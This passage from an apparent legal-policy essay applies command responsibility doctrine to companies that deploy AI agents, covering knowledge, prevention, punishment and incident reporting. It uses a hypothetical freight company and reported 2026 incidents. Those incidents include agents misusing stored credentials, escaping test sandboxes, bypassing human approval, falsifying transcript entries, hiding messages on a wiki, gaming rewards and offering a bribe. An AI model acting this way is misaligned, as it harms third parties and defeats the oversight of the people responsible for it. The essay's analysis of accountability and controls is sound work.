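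Reports also change, so a prosecutor should establish which version a deployer had when it launched its agents. In May, for example, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the second anticipating changes to the report. A deployer can also put little trust in a developer's reassurance once its own logs contradict it, much as Hirota could not rely on the War Ministry's broken promises.

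### How an organization knows anything

A company has no mind, so the law has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. *Operational Agency* describes a rule of senior-officer attribution, under which courts treat the intent of high-level officials as the corporation's own. If courts treat knowledge the same way, a test result that never leaves the engineering department does not count as the company's knowledge.

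American law also has a broader approach, called collective knowledge. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other American courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining facts that innocent employees knew separately.

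Suppose a tester at the freight company knows about the two test tasks, an engineer knows that agents can reach the stored port credential, and a manager knows that the agents will do 20,000 tasks a day. Nobody has all three facts. A court using senior-officer attribution might find that the company knew only the number of tasks, while a court using collective knowledge could combine all three facts and conclude that the company could foresee the cancellation. The second result is rather harsh if the three people had no reason to talk to one another, but fair if the company had a launch review that was supposed to bring such facts together, or if any sensible company its size would have had one. Under a "had reason to know" standard, a court could combine the facts if such a review existed or should have existed, without pretending that anybody actually knew all three.

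The Čelebići appeal judges required only that information be available to the superior, so even an unopened report could be enough. Read literally, the ruling might mean that Anthropic had reason to know about the false police tip as soon as its test logs recorded it, long before anyone there noticed.

That reading goes too far, because a company that keeps complete records would have reason to know of nearly everything its agents did. The same judges said that courts must consider the superior's specific situation. Information should count as available to a deployer if the deployer could have found it with a reasonable search. An unread monitoring alert in a manager's inbox would clearly count. A strange line in a long transcript might not, unless an ordinary automated search would have found it.

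*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that a business using AI may not learn of a risk because companies further up the supply chain keep it confidential or don't know they have created it. The risk may also arise only when parts from several companies interact. In that case, there may be nothing to disclose until the agent starts work.

A statute can help most when the relevant facts are confidential. Suppose the developer of the freight company's model knew that the model tended to use stored credentials but didn't tell the company. Command responsibility might not apply to either of them, because the company didn't know about the tendency and the developer had little control over the company's systems. That would leave an accountability gap. A legislature could require developers to tell customers about known types of misconduct and how often they occur in testing. The deployer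 would then have notice, and a developer that stayed silent would have breached its own duty.

### The incentive not to look

If the freight company had tested fewer tasks, it would probably have found nothing. At a true rate of 0.04%, the chance of finding nothing in n test tasks is 0.9996ⁿ.

| Test tasks | Chance of finding no events | Expected events per day after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 8 |
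| 2,500 | 37% | 8 |
| 5,000 | 14% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 8 |

A company that ran 500 tests on equally dangerous agents would have an 82% chance of seeing no alarming results. It would then be in a better legal position than the more careful freight company under "had reason to know", and its advantage would be even greater under conscious disregard. The same advantage would give companies a reason to keep no logs or to forbid testers to write to senior managers.

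Criminal courts partly address this through wilful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as knowing it. The person must already have some suspicion. *Operational Agency* points out, in discussing copyright, that a general instruction to an AI system is no evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. A company that suspected nothing because it never ran tests would probably not count as wilfully blind.

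Under a "should have known" test, a company cannot rely on ignorance that a competent company would have corrected. But the test also allows a company to be guilty of a serious offence through carelessness alone. In the case of the mayor Ignace Bagilishema, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges preferred not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence. They thought it unfair to convict someone on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined. A legislature can avoid that unfairness by defining the basis in a statute, but a small business might still not know how much testing was enough.

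A workable compromise is to keep "had reason to know" and add a limited duty to inquire. The statute would treat a deployer as having the information that ordinary testing before launch and ordinary log review afterwards would have produced. It would not treat the deployer as knowing things that only an investigation like METR's could uncover. Regulators could publish minimum numbers of test tasks for different uses, so that businesses would know the requirements in advance. How closely a company must monitor its agents after launch is largely a question about its measures.

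This duty is easier to enforce against deployers of agents than against commanders. A court's expert can often run the same model on 5,000 similar tasks and count the events, much as Järviniemi and colleagues replicated AISI's exercise, whereas nobody can send the same soldiers back to the same village to see what a competent commander would have noticed. The result is imperfect, since the developer may have withdrawn the model and the copy may recognize that it is being tested, but it would still be better evidence than a witness's opinion about what the company would have found.

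### Foreseeability and hindsight

Companies may reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, examines this defence in US negligence law for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents. It predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the agent reached it by a novel or obscure route. The article argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices, often to put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability and predictability, and are not inherent in advanced AI. It concludes that developers should not benefit from them.

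The article proposes relaxing foreseeability mainly when a court decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. At that stage, clear categories that favour claimants would replace detailed factual inquiries. Courts would still make those inquiries when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness, so that liability does not spread too far.

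One objection to this test is that everything looks foreseeable afterwards. Once an agent has cancelled a rival's bookings, it seems strange that nobody thought of it, and a lawyer can describe the event broadly enough to make it predictable. For example, anyone in 2026 could foresee that an agent might misuse its access, even though nobody could foresee that this agent would cancel 300 bookings with that credential. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

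The tribunals' rulings help to choose between the two descriptions. The judges in Krnojelac required notice of the specific offence. Notice of violence in general was too vague, but notice of a particular beating was not necessary. For the freight company, the offence is unauthorized use of another firm's credentials, which a company could predict and which is still narrow enough to serve as a real warning. Selbst's argument has less force at this level because a company can predict that an agent will sometimes do something without explaining why, as with the estimate of eight events a day, which required only a count.

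A court can also guard against hindsight by requiring evidence that the information existed before the harm, since Article 28(a) refers to "the circumstances at the time". The freight company's test results meet that requirement. Where the records are less clear, the court could give an independent engineer the company's files up to the day before the incident, without revealing what happened next, and ask for a list of the likely failures. If the actual failure is number 170 on a list of 200, the company has a fair argument that it had no real warning.

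The article's argument about design choices is stronger against developers than against deployers. The freight company chose to buy the model but did not decide how interpretable it would be. The argument is also about compensation, and it is harder to justify making foreseeability easier to prove when the result is a criminal conviction. If no ordinary test, log or published report would have revealed in advance what an agent did, a criminal court should acquit the deployer of failing to prevent it, and the injured firm would have to rely on civil law.

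## Judging whether the organization did enough to prevent the harm

A superior who controlled the perpetrators and knew of the danger can still avoid liability if they took all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes. The freight company would argue that it did enough, or that doing more would not have prevented the harm. The leading case is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, in which appeal judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) split three to two over how much a distant commander must do.

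### The conviction and acquittal of Bemba

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a rebel group with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president against a rebellion. The troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians before withdrawing in March 2003. Bemba commanded them from Congo and made only brief visits. In March 2016, after hearing 77 witnesses, the trial judges convicted him as a military commander and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

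Bemba responded to the reports of crimes by setting up an inquiry, having soldiers court-martialled, giving a speech to his troops, writing to the United Nations representative and sending further missions to look into the allegations. The trial judges listed eight responses and considered them all inadequate. The first inquiry had not pursued reports of rape, and only seven soldiers stood trial, for stealing minor items and small sums of money. The judges also thought Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed other things he could have done, including training his troops properly, keeping them away from civilians and dismissing offenders. He could also have withdrawn his troops in November, when he first considered it.

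The appeal judgment, ICC (2018), reversed the conviction. The majority held that a commander need not take "each and every possible measure". He may weigh a measure's effect on his operations and choose the least disruptive one, as long as he can reasonably expect it to work. The majority also warned against judging a commander in hindsight. Comparing the crimes with a list of things he might have done does not show that he acted unreasonably. Trial judges must identify specific measures that were available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander in a similar position would have taken.

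The majority found several errors in the conviction. The trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating in a foreign country. They had not addressed Bemba's statement that he wrote to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry. They had let his concern for the MLC's reputation affect how they judged everything he did, although a commander can protect his army's image and prevent crimes at the same time. They had faulted him for not redeploying his troops, although the prosecutors had never told him he would have to answer for that. They had not estimated the number of crimes, although measures that are inadequate against 500 crimes may be adequate against 20. After the majority removed the acts that fell outside the charges, the conviction covered one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage.

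The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. In their *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018), they pointed out that Bemba had investigated abroad, because two of his missions worked in the Central African Republic during the campaign. They complained that the majority had looked at a small fraction of the evidence and acquitted him without deciding what he should have done. They also doubted that what a commander *should* have done is a less hypothetical question than what he *could* have done, since both concern measures that nobody took.

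Outside critics worried about the precedent. One expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority's standard was "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warned that distant commanders might use the ruling to shirk their duties.

On the facts, the dissenters seem to have the better case, because seven trials for petty theft are a poor response to reports of rape and murder. But the majority's method is the right one for a criminal court, because a defendant can answer a charge that he should have taken a particular step at a particular time, given what he knew and how difficult it would have been, but can hardly answer a general charge that he could have done more.

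### Distance and delegation

In a separate opinion, two judges in the majority, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, placed the main duty to prevent crimes on the soldier's immediate commander (ICC, 2018). In their view, senior commanders may normally rely on the officers below them but must step in when one of those officers cannot or will not control the troops.

This reasoning does little to excuse the freight company. There are no lower-level commanders between the company and its 400 agents, so the company is their immediate commander. Distance is also a weaker excuse for a deployer than it was for Bemba, whose difficulties mostly concerned gathering evidence abroad. The agent acts inside the port's booking system, but the freight company holds its credentials and transcripts. The company may need the port's help to investigate the damage, but it can revoke the agent's credentials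 itself.

The reasoning fits better when a deployer relies on a contractor. The Bemba majority held that judges cannot blame a commander for the failings of an independent inquiry he set up unless four things are true:

1. The failings were serious enough.
2. The commander knew about them.
3. It was possible to correct them.
4. He had the authority to do so.

In the case of Anthropic's intrusions, Irregular built the tests, and by Anthropic's account neither company knew that the machines had internet access. The failing was serious and probably easy to correct, but Anthropic would escape blame under the second condition. That result is generous, because trying to open a public web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the mistake.

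### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

In English, Article 28's phrase "as a result of" the superior's failure can describe the crimes, which would require prosecutors to prove that the failure caused them. It can also describe the superior's responsibility, and then it only explains why the superior is liable. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison say the French and Chinese texts favour the second reading.

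The judges in the Bemba case never agreed on what causal link, if any, was required between a commander's failure and the crimes. The pre-trial judges thought it was enough if the failure had increased the risk of the crimes. Steiner (2016), one of the trial judges, wanted a high probability that proper control would have prevented them. Her colleague Kuniko Ozaki asked whether the crimes were a reasonably foreseeable result of the failure. On appeal, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison required no causal link, but the dissenters did.

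Those who reject a causation requirement rightly point out that a commander who fails to report a crime after it has happened cannot have caused it. Monageng and Hofmański reply that leaving one crime unpunished can cause the next. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison accept that this is possible, but they would want proof that the later offenders knew about the commander's inaction and that it influenced them. They add that a commander who does nothing has not increased the risk. The dissenters' main argument is that convicting people of crimes to which they made no causal contribution is unfair, because punishment requires personal fault. The treaty's drafting history does not settle the matter. Some lawyers infer from the drafters' silence that they did not mean to add a causation requirement to existing law, but Steiner would infer nothing from it.

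The majority's third judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, discussed omissions in a separate opinion, ICC (2018). He cited a railway gatekeeper whom an English court convicted of manslaughter for leaving a crossing gate open, and a textbook example of a man who leaves a friend's house unlocked, letting in a thief. Eboe-Osuji thought a commander does more than leave a door open, because the commander trains, arms and deploys the people who do the harm.

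That is a strong answer to the claim that inaction leaves the risk unchanged. The MLC's soldiers were no danger to Central African civilians until somebody sent them there, just as the freight company's agents were no danger to the other firm until the company launched them. Launching without safeguards increased the risk compared with not launching at all.

Causation is also easier to test with software than with soldiers. An expert can run similar tasks with and without the safeguard the organization lacked and count the incidents. The table uses the example of a person who must approve risky actions to show how the result would affect a prosecution under each rule.

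| What the prosecutor must prove | The safeguard stops 90% of incidents | The safeguard stops 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The crime would not have happened with the safeguard | Doubtful, if judges insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt | No |
| The safeguard would very probably have prevented the crime | Yes | No |
| Its absence increased the risk | Yes | Yes |
| No causal link | Nothing to prove | Nothing to prove |

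Details of the incident can matter more than the average. The freight company's agent cancelled 300 bookings one at a time, so a reviewer would have had up to 300 chances to notice. But a reviewer who wrongly accepted the first cancellation might have accepted the rest for the same reason.

For a statute about AI agents, the best test of a failure to prevent is probably whether there is a high probability that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. Without any causal requirement, a court could convict a company in PocketOS's position for lacking a ten-minute halt procedure that could not have stopped a nine-second deletion. A rule based only on increased risk has much the same fault, since almost any missing safeguard increases the risk a little.

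### Six measures, from the decision to deploy to the halt

A deployer can take measures to prevent harm at several points, beginning before the agent exists. At each point, a court needs evidence that the measure was in use, because a written policy is easy to produce.

| Measure | Evidence that it was real | Sign that it existed only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to deploy | A dated decision, and examples of uses the company refused or postponed | An identical form for every use, always approved |
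| Limiting access | The machine's settings and credential list on the day, with a record of blocked attempts | A rule against misusing passwords that remain within reach |
| Testing in the actual setting | Results using the live tools and permissions, and changes the company made in response | The developer's general test scores |
| Approving risky actions | Refusals as well as approvals, and the time reviewers spent on each | Thousands of approvals, a few seconds apart |
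| Monitoring | Alerts that somebody opened and acted on | Logs that nobody searches |
| Halting | Timed drills that stopped every agent | A switch that nobody has tried |

Deciding to deploy an agent includes choosing its task. The lawyers in IMDA's working group thought that a poor choice of use case could itself fall below the standard of care. The freight company could have kept much of the benefit by letting its agents look up bookings and draft changes but not cancel anything.

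Limiting an agent's access can push it towards another route. *Deviant Machines* finds a common pattern in the 2026 incidents, in which an agent had a goal, found the permitted way to reach it blocked, and used its own way instead. It recommends guarding the forbidden routes, setting feasible goals and providing "sanctioned exits", which are approved ways for the agent to stop. The freight company could let an agent return a booking as impossible without counting that as a failure. This takes very little effort, and a company that punishes every unfinished task would find it hard to explain why it had no such option.

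Test results go out of date. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* discusses "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. A company therefore needs to repeat its tests after launch, especially after changing the agent's model or tools.

Requiring human approval works only if the agent cannot bypass it. IMDA describes a case in which an agent had fixed a software bug but needed the head of engineering to authorize the release. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a workaround. Reviewers can also fail by approving whatever the agent suggests. A company can measure this by planting dangerous requests among the genuine ones. If reviewers refuse 45 of 50 planted requests, the best estimate is that they would refuse 90% of such requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%.

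Training can also make a model harder to monitor. *Deviant Machines* cites experiments in which penalizing what models wrote in their visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. A model trained never to write down a plan to steal a password may still steal it, but without the warning a written plan would have given. Most deployers do not train models, but before relying on transcripts to catch misconduct, they should ask whether the developer trained the model this way.

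### What current standards require

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is the main binding rule written specifically for deployers. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also monitor the system, report incidents, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

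These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments negotiated in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Since the start date has already changed once, deployers should check the Act's current text before relying on these dates.

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers agents in general and follows much the same order as the table above. It recommends that organizations choose suitable uses, limit an agent's access and autonomy, and decide which actions need human approval. It also recommends testing agents before launch, monitoring them afterwards, and giving users the information and training they need. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain answerable under ordinary law for what their agents do.

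Booking freight is probably not a high-risk use under the EU Act, so Article 26 would not bind the freight company even after it takes effect. Singapore's framework describes the company's situation much better but is not binding. A court could still use it as evidence of what a reasonably diligent deployer does, which is the comparison the Bemba majority required. Neither document states how much testing or review is enough, and IMDA's working group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards is reasonable. A court has to work that out from the costs and risks of the particular use.

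### The freight company's approval step

Based on its tests, the freight company could expect eight credential incidents a day. Suppose a routine incident costs $3,000 to fix, or $24,000 a day for all eight. An approval step that stops 90% of them would prevent $21,600 of losses a day. If the step costs $4,000 a day to run, it would save a net $17,600 a day, and the company would struggle to defend leaving it out.

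This calculation has to include other people's losses. A company that counted only its own losses might decide to save the $4,000, because other firms would pay for most of the incidents.

The budget also limits how much the reviewers can do. If they cost $50 an hour, $4,000 buys 80 hours of work a day. Spread over all 20,000 tasks, that is about 14 seconds each, which is too short for a proper review. If software picks out the 400 riskiest tasks, reviewers have 12 minutes for each. The 90% figure is plausible only if the company selects tasks in a similar way.

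The approval step is worthwhile only if there are more than roughly 1.5 incidents a day, and the company's tests had narrowed the rate only to between about 1 and 29 a day.

| Incidents per day | Losses without approval | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $2,700 | –$1,300 |
| 8 | $24,000 | $21,600 | $17,600 |
| 29 | $87,000 | $78,300 | $74,300 |

On launch day the company could therefore argue, though not very convincingly, that approval might have been a waste of money. After ten days it could no longer argue this, because it could estimate from its own logs that there were between about 6 and 10 incidents a day. The table also leaves out rare disasters. If one incident in a hundred costs another firm $600,000, the average cost of an incident rises by $6,000, and approval is worth its cost even at one incident a day.

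Suppose instead that the company had moved the stored credentials out of the agents' reach, for $500 a day, and that this stopped 80% of incidents. The remaining 1.6 incidents a day would cost $4,800. If approval still stopped 90% of those, it would prevent $4,320 of losses a day for $4,000, a net saving of $320. A prosecutor could still truthfully say that the company had no approval step, but that would now be weak evidence that it had done too little. The majority in Bemba's case allowed for this when it let commanders choose the least disruptive measure that should work.

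### A harm that no test suggested

Now suppose one of the agents offers a port scheduler a $200 gift card to move a ship up the queue. The scheduler accepts, another ship waits two extra days, and its cargo of medicines spoils at a cost of $1 million. There had been no sign in any test, log or published report that the model would offer bribes.

The earlier calculation can't be used here because nobody knows the bribery rate. Finding no bribes in 5,000 test tasks is consistent with anything from zero to about 12 bribes a day. At $1 million per bribe, the expected loss is between zero and $12 million a day. Depending on the true figure, the justified response would range from taking no precautions to shutting the company down.

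Van den Wyngaert and Morrison suggest that commanders need only general measures, such as discipline and clear rules, against the generic risk that troops may commit some crime, but need specific measures once they learn of a more specific risk. For AI agents, the general measures would include spending limits, complete logs and a working way to stop the agent, which are useful even against harms that nobody has thought of.

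Whether the freight company did enough would then depend on how the agent got the gift card. If the agent could spend any amount on anything, the company lacked a basic safeguard that the risk of ordinary fraud would have justified. If the agent was limited to $300 a day for port fees and small supplies, it is hard to name another measure that a diligent company would have added before the first bribe.

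### Hindsight and paperwork

Companies have reason to fear that a court will treat every accident as proof that some measure was missing. In a sense one always is, because not deploying the agent would have prevented the harm. *Deviant Machines* makes a similar point about judging by results, which nobody can know at the time they have to act to prevent harm. It cites an incident in a UK AI Security Institute test that turned out harmless only because a human refused to accept an agent's malicious code. Whether a deployer's precautions were adequate does not depend on good or bad luck of that kind.

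The Bemba majority's method gives companies considerable protection against being judged in hindsight. A statute could require the charge to name each measure the company should have taken. The prosecutor would then have to show that the company had the relevant information beforehand, that the measure was worth the burden, and that it would very probably have worked. Under this rule, the freight company would lose on the stored credentials if it had done nothing about them, but would probably win on the bribe if it had set a sensible spending limit.

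The majority that acquitted Bemba required commanders to act in good faith and to make a genuine attempt to prevent the crimes, so a thick file of procedures should not be enough by itself for a company to escape responsibility. The fear that it would be enough has some force, since Bemba too could point to a series of inquiries and letters. The majority objected only to treating concern for reputation as proof of bad faith. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* criticizes this part of the judgment, but even it claims only that motives *can* be relevant. An approval step added to please an insurer can still prevent harm, so the company should be judged on whether the step works. Testing it with planted requests can show that more reliably than evidence about anyone's motives.

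The requirement that the commander knew about the failings creates the most serious loophole. If courts applied it to safeguards generally, a company that never tested its approval step could say it did not know its reviewers were accepting everything. The limited duty to inquire should therefore cover safeguards as well as agents, so that a deployer is treated as knowing about any defect that a routine check would have revealed.

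The Bemba majority held that an accused commander does not have to prove that his measures were sufficient, but some corporate offences require the company to prove that it had reasonable procedures. For AI agents, the prosecution could keep the burden of proof, while the deployer could be required to preserve and produce records of its safeguards. If a company claimed that people reviewed every cancellation but could not produce any record of a reviewer refusing one, a court could reasonably infer that nobody was really reviewing them.

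## Judging what the organization did afterwards

A commander who learns of a crime he could not have prevented must still punish the offender or submit the matter to the competent authorities. The freight company is in a similar position when it discovers that its agent has cancelled another firm's bookings. It is too late to prevent the cancellations, but the company still has to decide whom to tell and what to do about the agent.

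### A duty separate from prevention

The appeal judges in Blaškić's case explained that the two duties concern different crimes, since a superior has to prevent the crimes that subordinates have yet to commit and punish those they have already committed. Doing one does not make up for neglecting the other. Blaškić's trial judges had held that a commander who knew crimes were coming and let them happen could not put this right by punishing the offenders later. By the same reasoning, a frank report after an incident does not excuse a company that ignored the warnings, and a company with excellent precautions can still be at fault if it hides what its agent did.

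A superior does not have to punish the crime himself, but if he lacks the power to, he has to find out what happened and report it. The ICTY considered how much this requires in the case of Ljube Boškoski, who was Macedonia's interior minister in August 2001, when police attacked the village of Ljuboten and killed ethnic Albanian civilians. The judges acquitted him. Officials had told an investigating judge and the public prosecutor about the deaths, and the appeal judges held in 2010 that a report can be enough if it is likely to trigger an investigation. This test is useful for companies because it depends on what the recipient can do with the report.

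### Superiors who take over later

The tribunals never settled whether a new commander must punish crimes his soldiers committed before he took over. Amir Kubura took command of a Bosnian army brigade in April 1993, and prosecutors charged him with failing to punish crimes its soldiers had committed in January. In 2003 the ICTY's appeal judges dismissed those charges by three votes to two, because the majority found no established rule that supported them. The dissenters thought a new commander who learns of the crimes has the same power to punish them as the old one, and therefore the same duty.

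In Orić's appeal in 2008, three of the five judges disagreed with the 2003 ruling, but the court declined to reconsider it. Trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone agreed with the dissenters the following year. At the International Criminal Court, pre-trial judges in Bemba's case instead required that the commander had control at least when the crimes were about to happen.

For companies, this disagreement matters most when a business is sold. Suppose a larger carrier buys the freight company a month after the cancellations, finds the transcript and does not report it. Under the 2003 ruling the buyer is not liable, although it now holds the evidence and controls the agents. The dissenters' rule is better here, provided that the offence is failing to report and not the agent's original act. It would be harsh to convict the buyer of sabotage that happened under the previous owner,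 but it is fair to expect the buyer to report what it found.

### What punishment could mean for an agent

Most purposes of punishment do not apply when the offender is software. The threat of punishment deters people who remember it and care about avoiding it. An agent is a single run of a model, and the next run has no record of the agent being switched off unless somebody adds it to the instructions or the training data. Developers do penalize models during training, which changes the models' behaviour by altering the models themselves. This is more like repairing a car's brakes than fining its driver, and a badly chosen penalty can teach the model to conceal misconduct.

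Switching off one agent will not deter the freight company's other 399 either. It might deter other companies if it brought publicity or expense. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, whose work Scharf and Bazzy cite, considered whether convicting an AI system could usefully put pressure on the people behind it, and concluded that modest changes to the law governing those people would be better.

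Condemning an agent is pointless for a similar reason. Condemnation is addressed to the wrongdoer and the public, and publicly blaming the software might even help the company by suggesting that the fault lay elsewhere. Slabe argues that a criminal conviction expresses condemnation, whereas damages only move money between two parties. That argument concerns convicting companies, where there is somebody to receive the message.

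Of the purposes of punishment, incapacitation carries over best to AI agents, but it has to target the cause of the incidents. A commander who locks up a violent soldier removes most of the danger that soldier poses to civilians, but a company that deletes one of many identical agents removes almost none of the risk. The freight company expects eight credential incidents a day from its 400 identical agents, and permanently retiring the one that cancelled the bookings would lower that number to 7.98. The agents' tendency to cause these incidents comes from the model, and their opportunity comes from the stored credentials, so the company has to change one or the other.

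Repair also survives, though an agent has no money and cannot make amends. The company has to do it.

### What each company can do

| Response | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access | Can revoke the agent's credentials and tools | Can suspend the customer's account |
| Change the model | Can switch to another model or version | Can retrain the model and replace every copy it hosts |
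| Preserve evidence | Has the instructions, permissions and access records | Has the exact model version, and perhaps the requests and replies |
| Repair the harm | Can tell the victim, correct false records and pay compensation | Can warn other customers with the same problem |

Only the developer can reduce the danger for everyone. If 1,000 customers used the model as heavily as the freight company does, with the same results, there would be 8,000 credential incidents a day. Retraining that halved the rate would prevent 4,000 of them, while the freight company could prevent eight at most. The developer can retrain the model to fix the problem only if it knows about it, which is one reason to require deployers to report incidents to their suppliers as well as to the authorities.

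A company that hurries to replace a misbehaving model may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so it should first save the transcripts, the machine's settings and the list of credentials, and ask the developer to keep the model version. The victim's losses may grow in the meantime. If the port could have restored 250 of the 300 bookings after a call on the same day, making that call would have reduced the other firm's loss from $600,000 to $100,000. The company should therefore cut off the agent's access and tell the victim before starting any lengthy inquiry.

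A deployer should not leave the whole inquiry to its supplier. *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes this point about attacks on software suppliers. The supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the deployer still has to document what happened inside its own systems.

### Discipline for the people responsible

Scharf and Bazzy would discipline the humans responsible rather than the system. They want investigators to trace the decision through the system's records, which they call an objective account of its internal operations. That description is optimistic, since METR's team found false entries in OpenAI's transcripts, but records are still the right place to start.

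This approach could lead to a search for someone to blame. An investigator who assumes that a responsible human must exist will usually find one, often a junior employee who was nearby. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the freight company, it might be the clerk who typed the shipping request, or the tester who recorded the two odd results but did not press the point. Disciplining the tester would be especially foolish because future testers would then record less.

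This is a good objection to starting with a list of suspects, but not to discipline itself. An investigation can start with the missing safeguard, then ask who had the power to add it and what that person knew. If a manager saw the test report and launched anyway, discipline is fair. If the answer is nobody, the investigation's report should say so, because a company that always finds someone to blame probably isn't investigating very carefully.

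### How the companies responded in 2026

Reporting is the part of this duty that applies best to AI agents, because it does not require a subordinate with a guilty mind or anyone who can suffer punishment. It is also easy to check, because a report has a date and a recipient.

By this standard, OpenAI responded well to the Hugging Face attack once it had come forward. It allowed outsiders to investigate and worked with Hugging Face to repair the damage. In its postmortem of 26 August, as Slabe describes it, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and cited agents that gamed their rewards, persisted with apparently impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals. But OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face published its own account, when staying silent would have been hard.

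OpenAI's record on other incidents is weaker. Researchers discovered that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there, passing messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the takeover happened in the spring and that OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

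A company also has to stop the conduct from recurring. Fortune reported that in August OpenAI announced that monitoring tools would alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff would halt the run if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. After the automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A pause is the closest equivalent to withdrawing troops, and 11 days was a real sacrifice for a company competing hard on speed. OpenAI's response is less impressive, however, because the August measure did not work.

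Anthropic's disclosures in July are better evidence of good faith, because the victims it reached had not noticed anything. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. It later built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the command runs, and alerts a person.

Anthropic handled the false police tip less well. Police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in total. Most of the delay was therefore a failure of monitoring, which belongs under the knowledge test. The duty to report began on the 73rd day at the latest, and nine days is slow for telling police that a witness statement in a homicide case is fictitious.

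Other conduct had gone unnoticed for longer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department in October. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This was the right kind of incapacitation, because it removed the opportunity to repeat the conduct from every agent being evaluated at once.

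### The White House's demand

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It called the process "not optional". It also told Anthropic to be open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone harmed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

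This is close in substance to the duty of a commander who learns of a crime, with repair in place of punishment, but it is much weaker as law. Curi and colleagues note that the statement specifies no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" is. It also puts the duty on companies for incidents "involving their models". If the freight company's agent cancels bookings, that wording seems to require the developer to report something it may not know about, and it leaves out the deployer, which has the logs.

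Federal agencies supplied some of the missing definitions a week later, in voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. An attack that an outsider directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, does not count as a control incident. The freight case probably would count if the company had told its agents to use only the credentials it gave them.

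### Whether American law required a report

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three states had passed laws requiring AI developers to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that arguably none of them required a report. Their shared definition has four categories, three of which require serious harm that did not occur in this case, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

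The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the test was probably not designed to elicit this behaviour, but they were unsure about the deception and doubted that the incident showed the required increase in risk. METR's team later found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. This makes the deception easier to prove, but the increase in risk is as uncertain as before.

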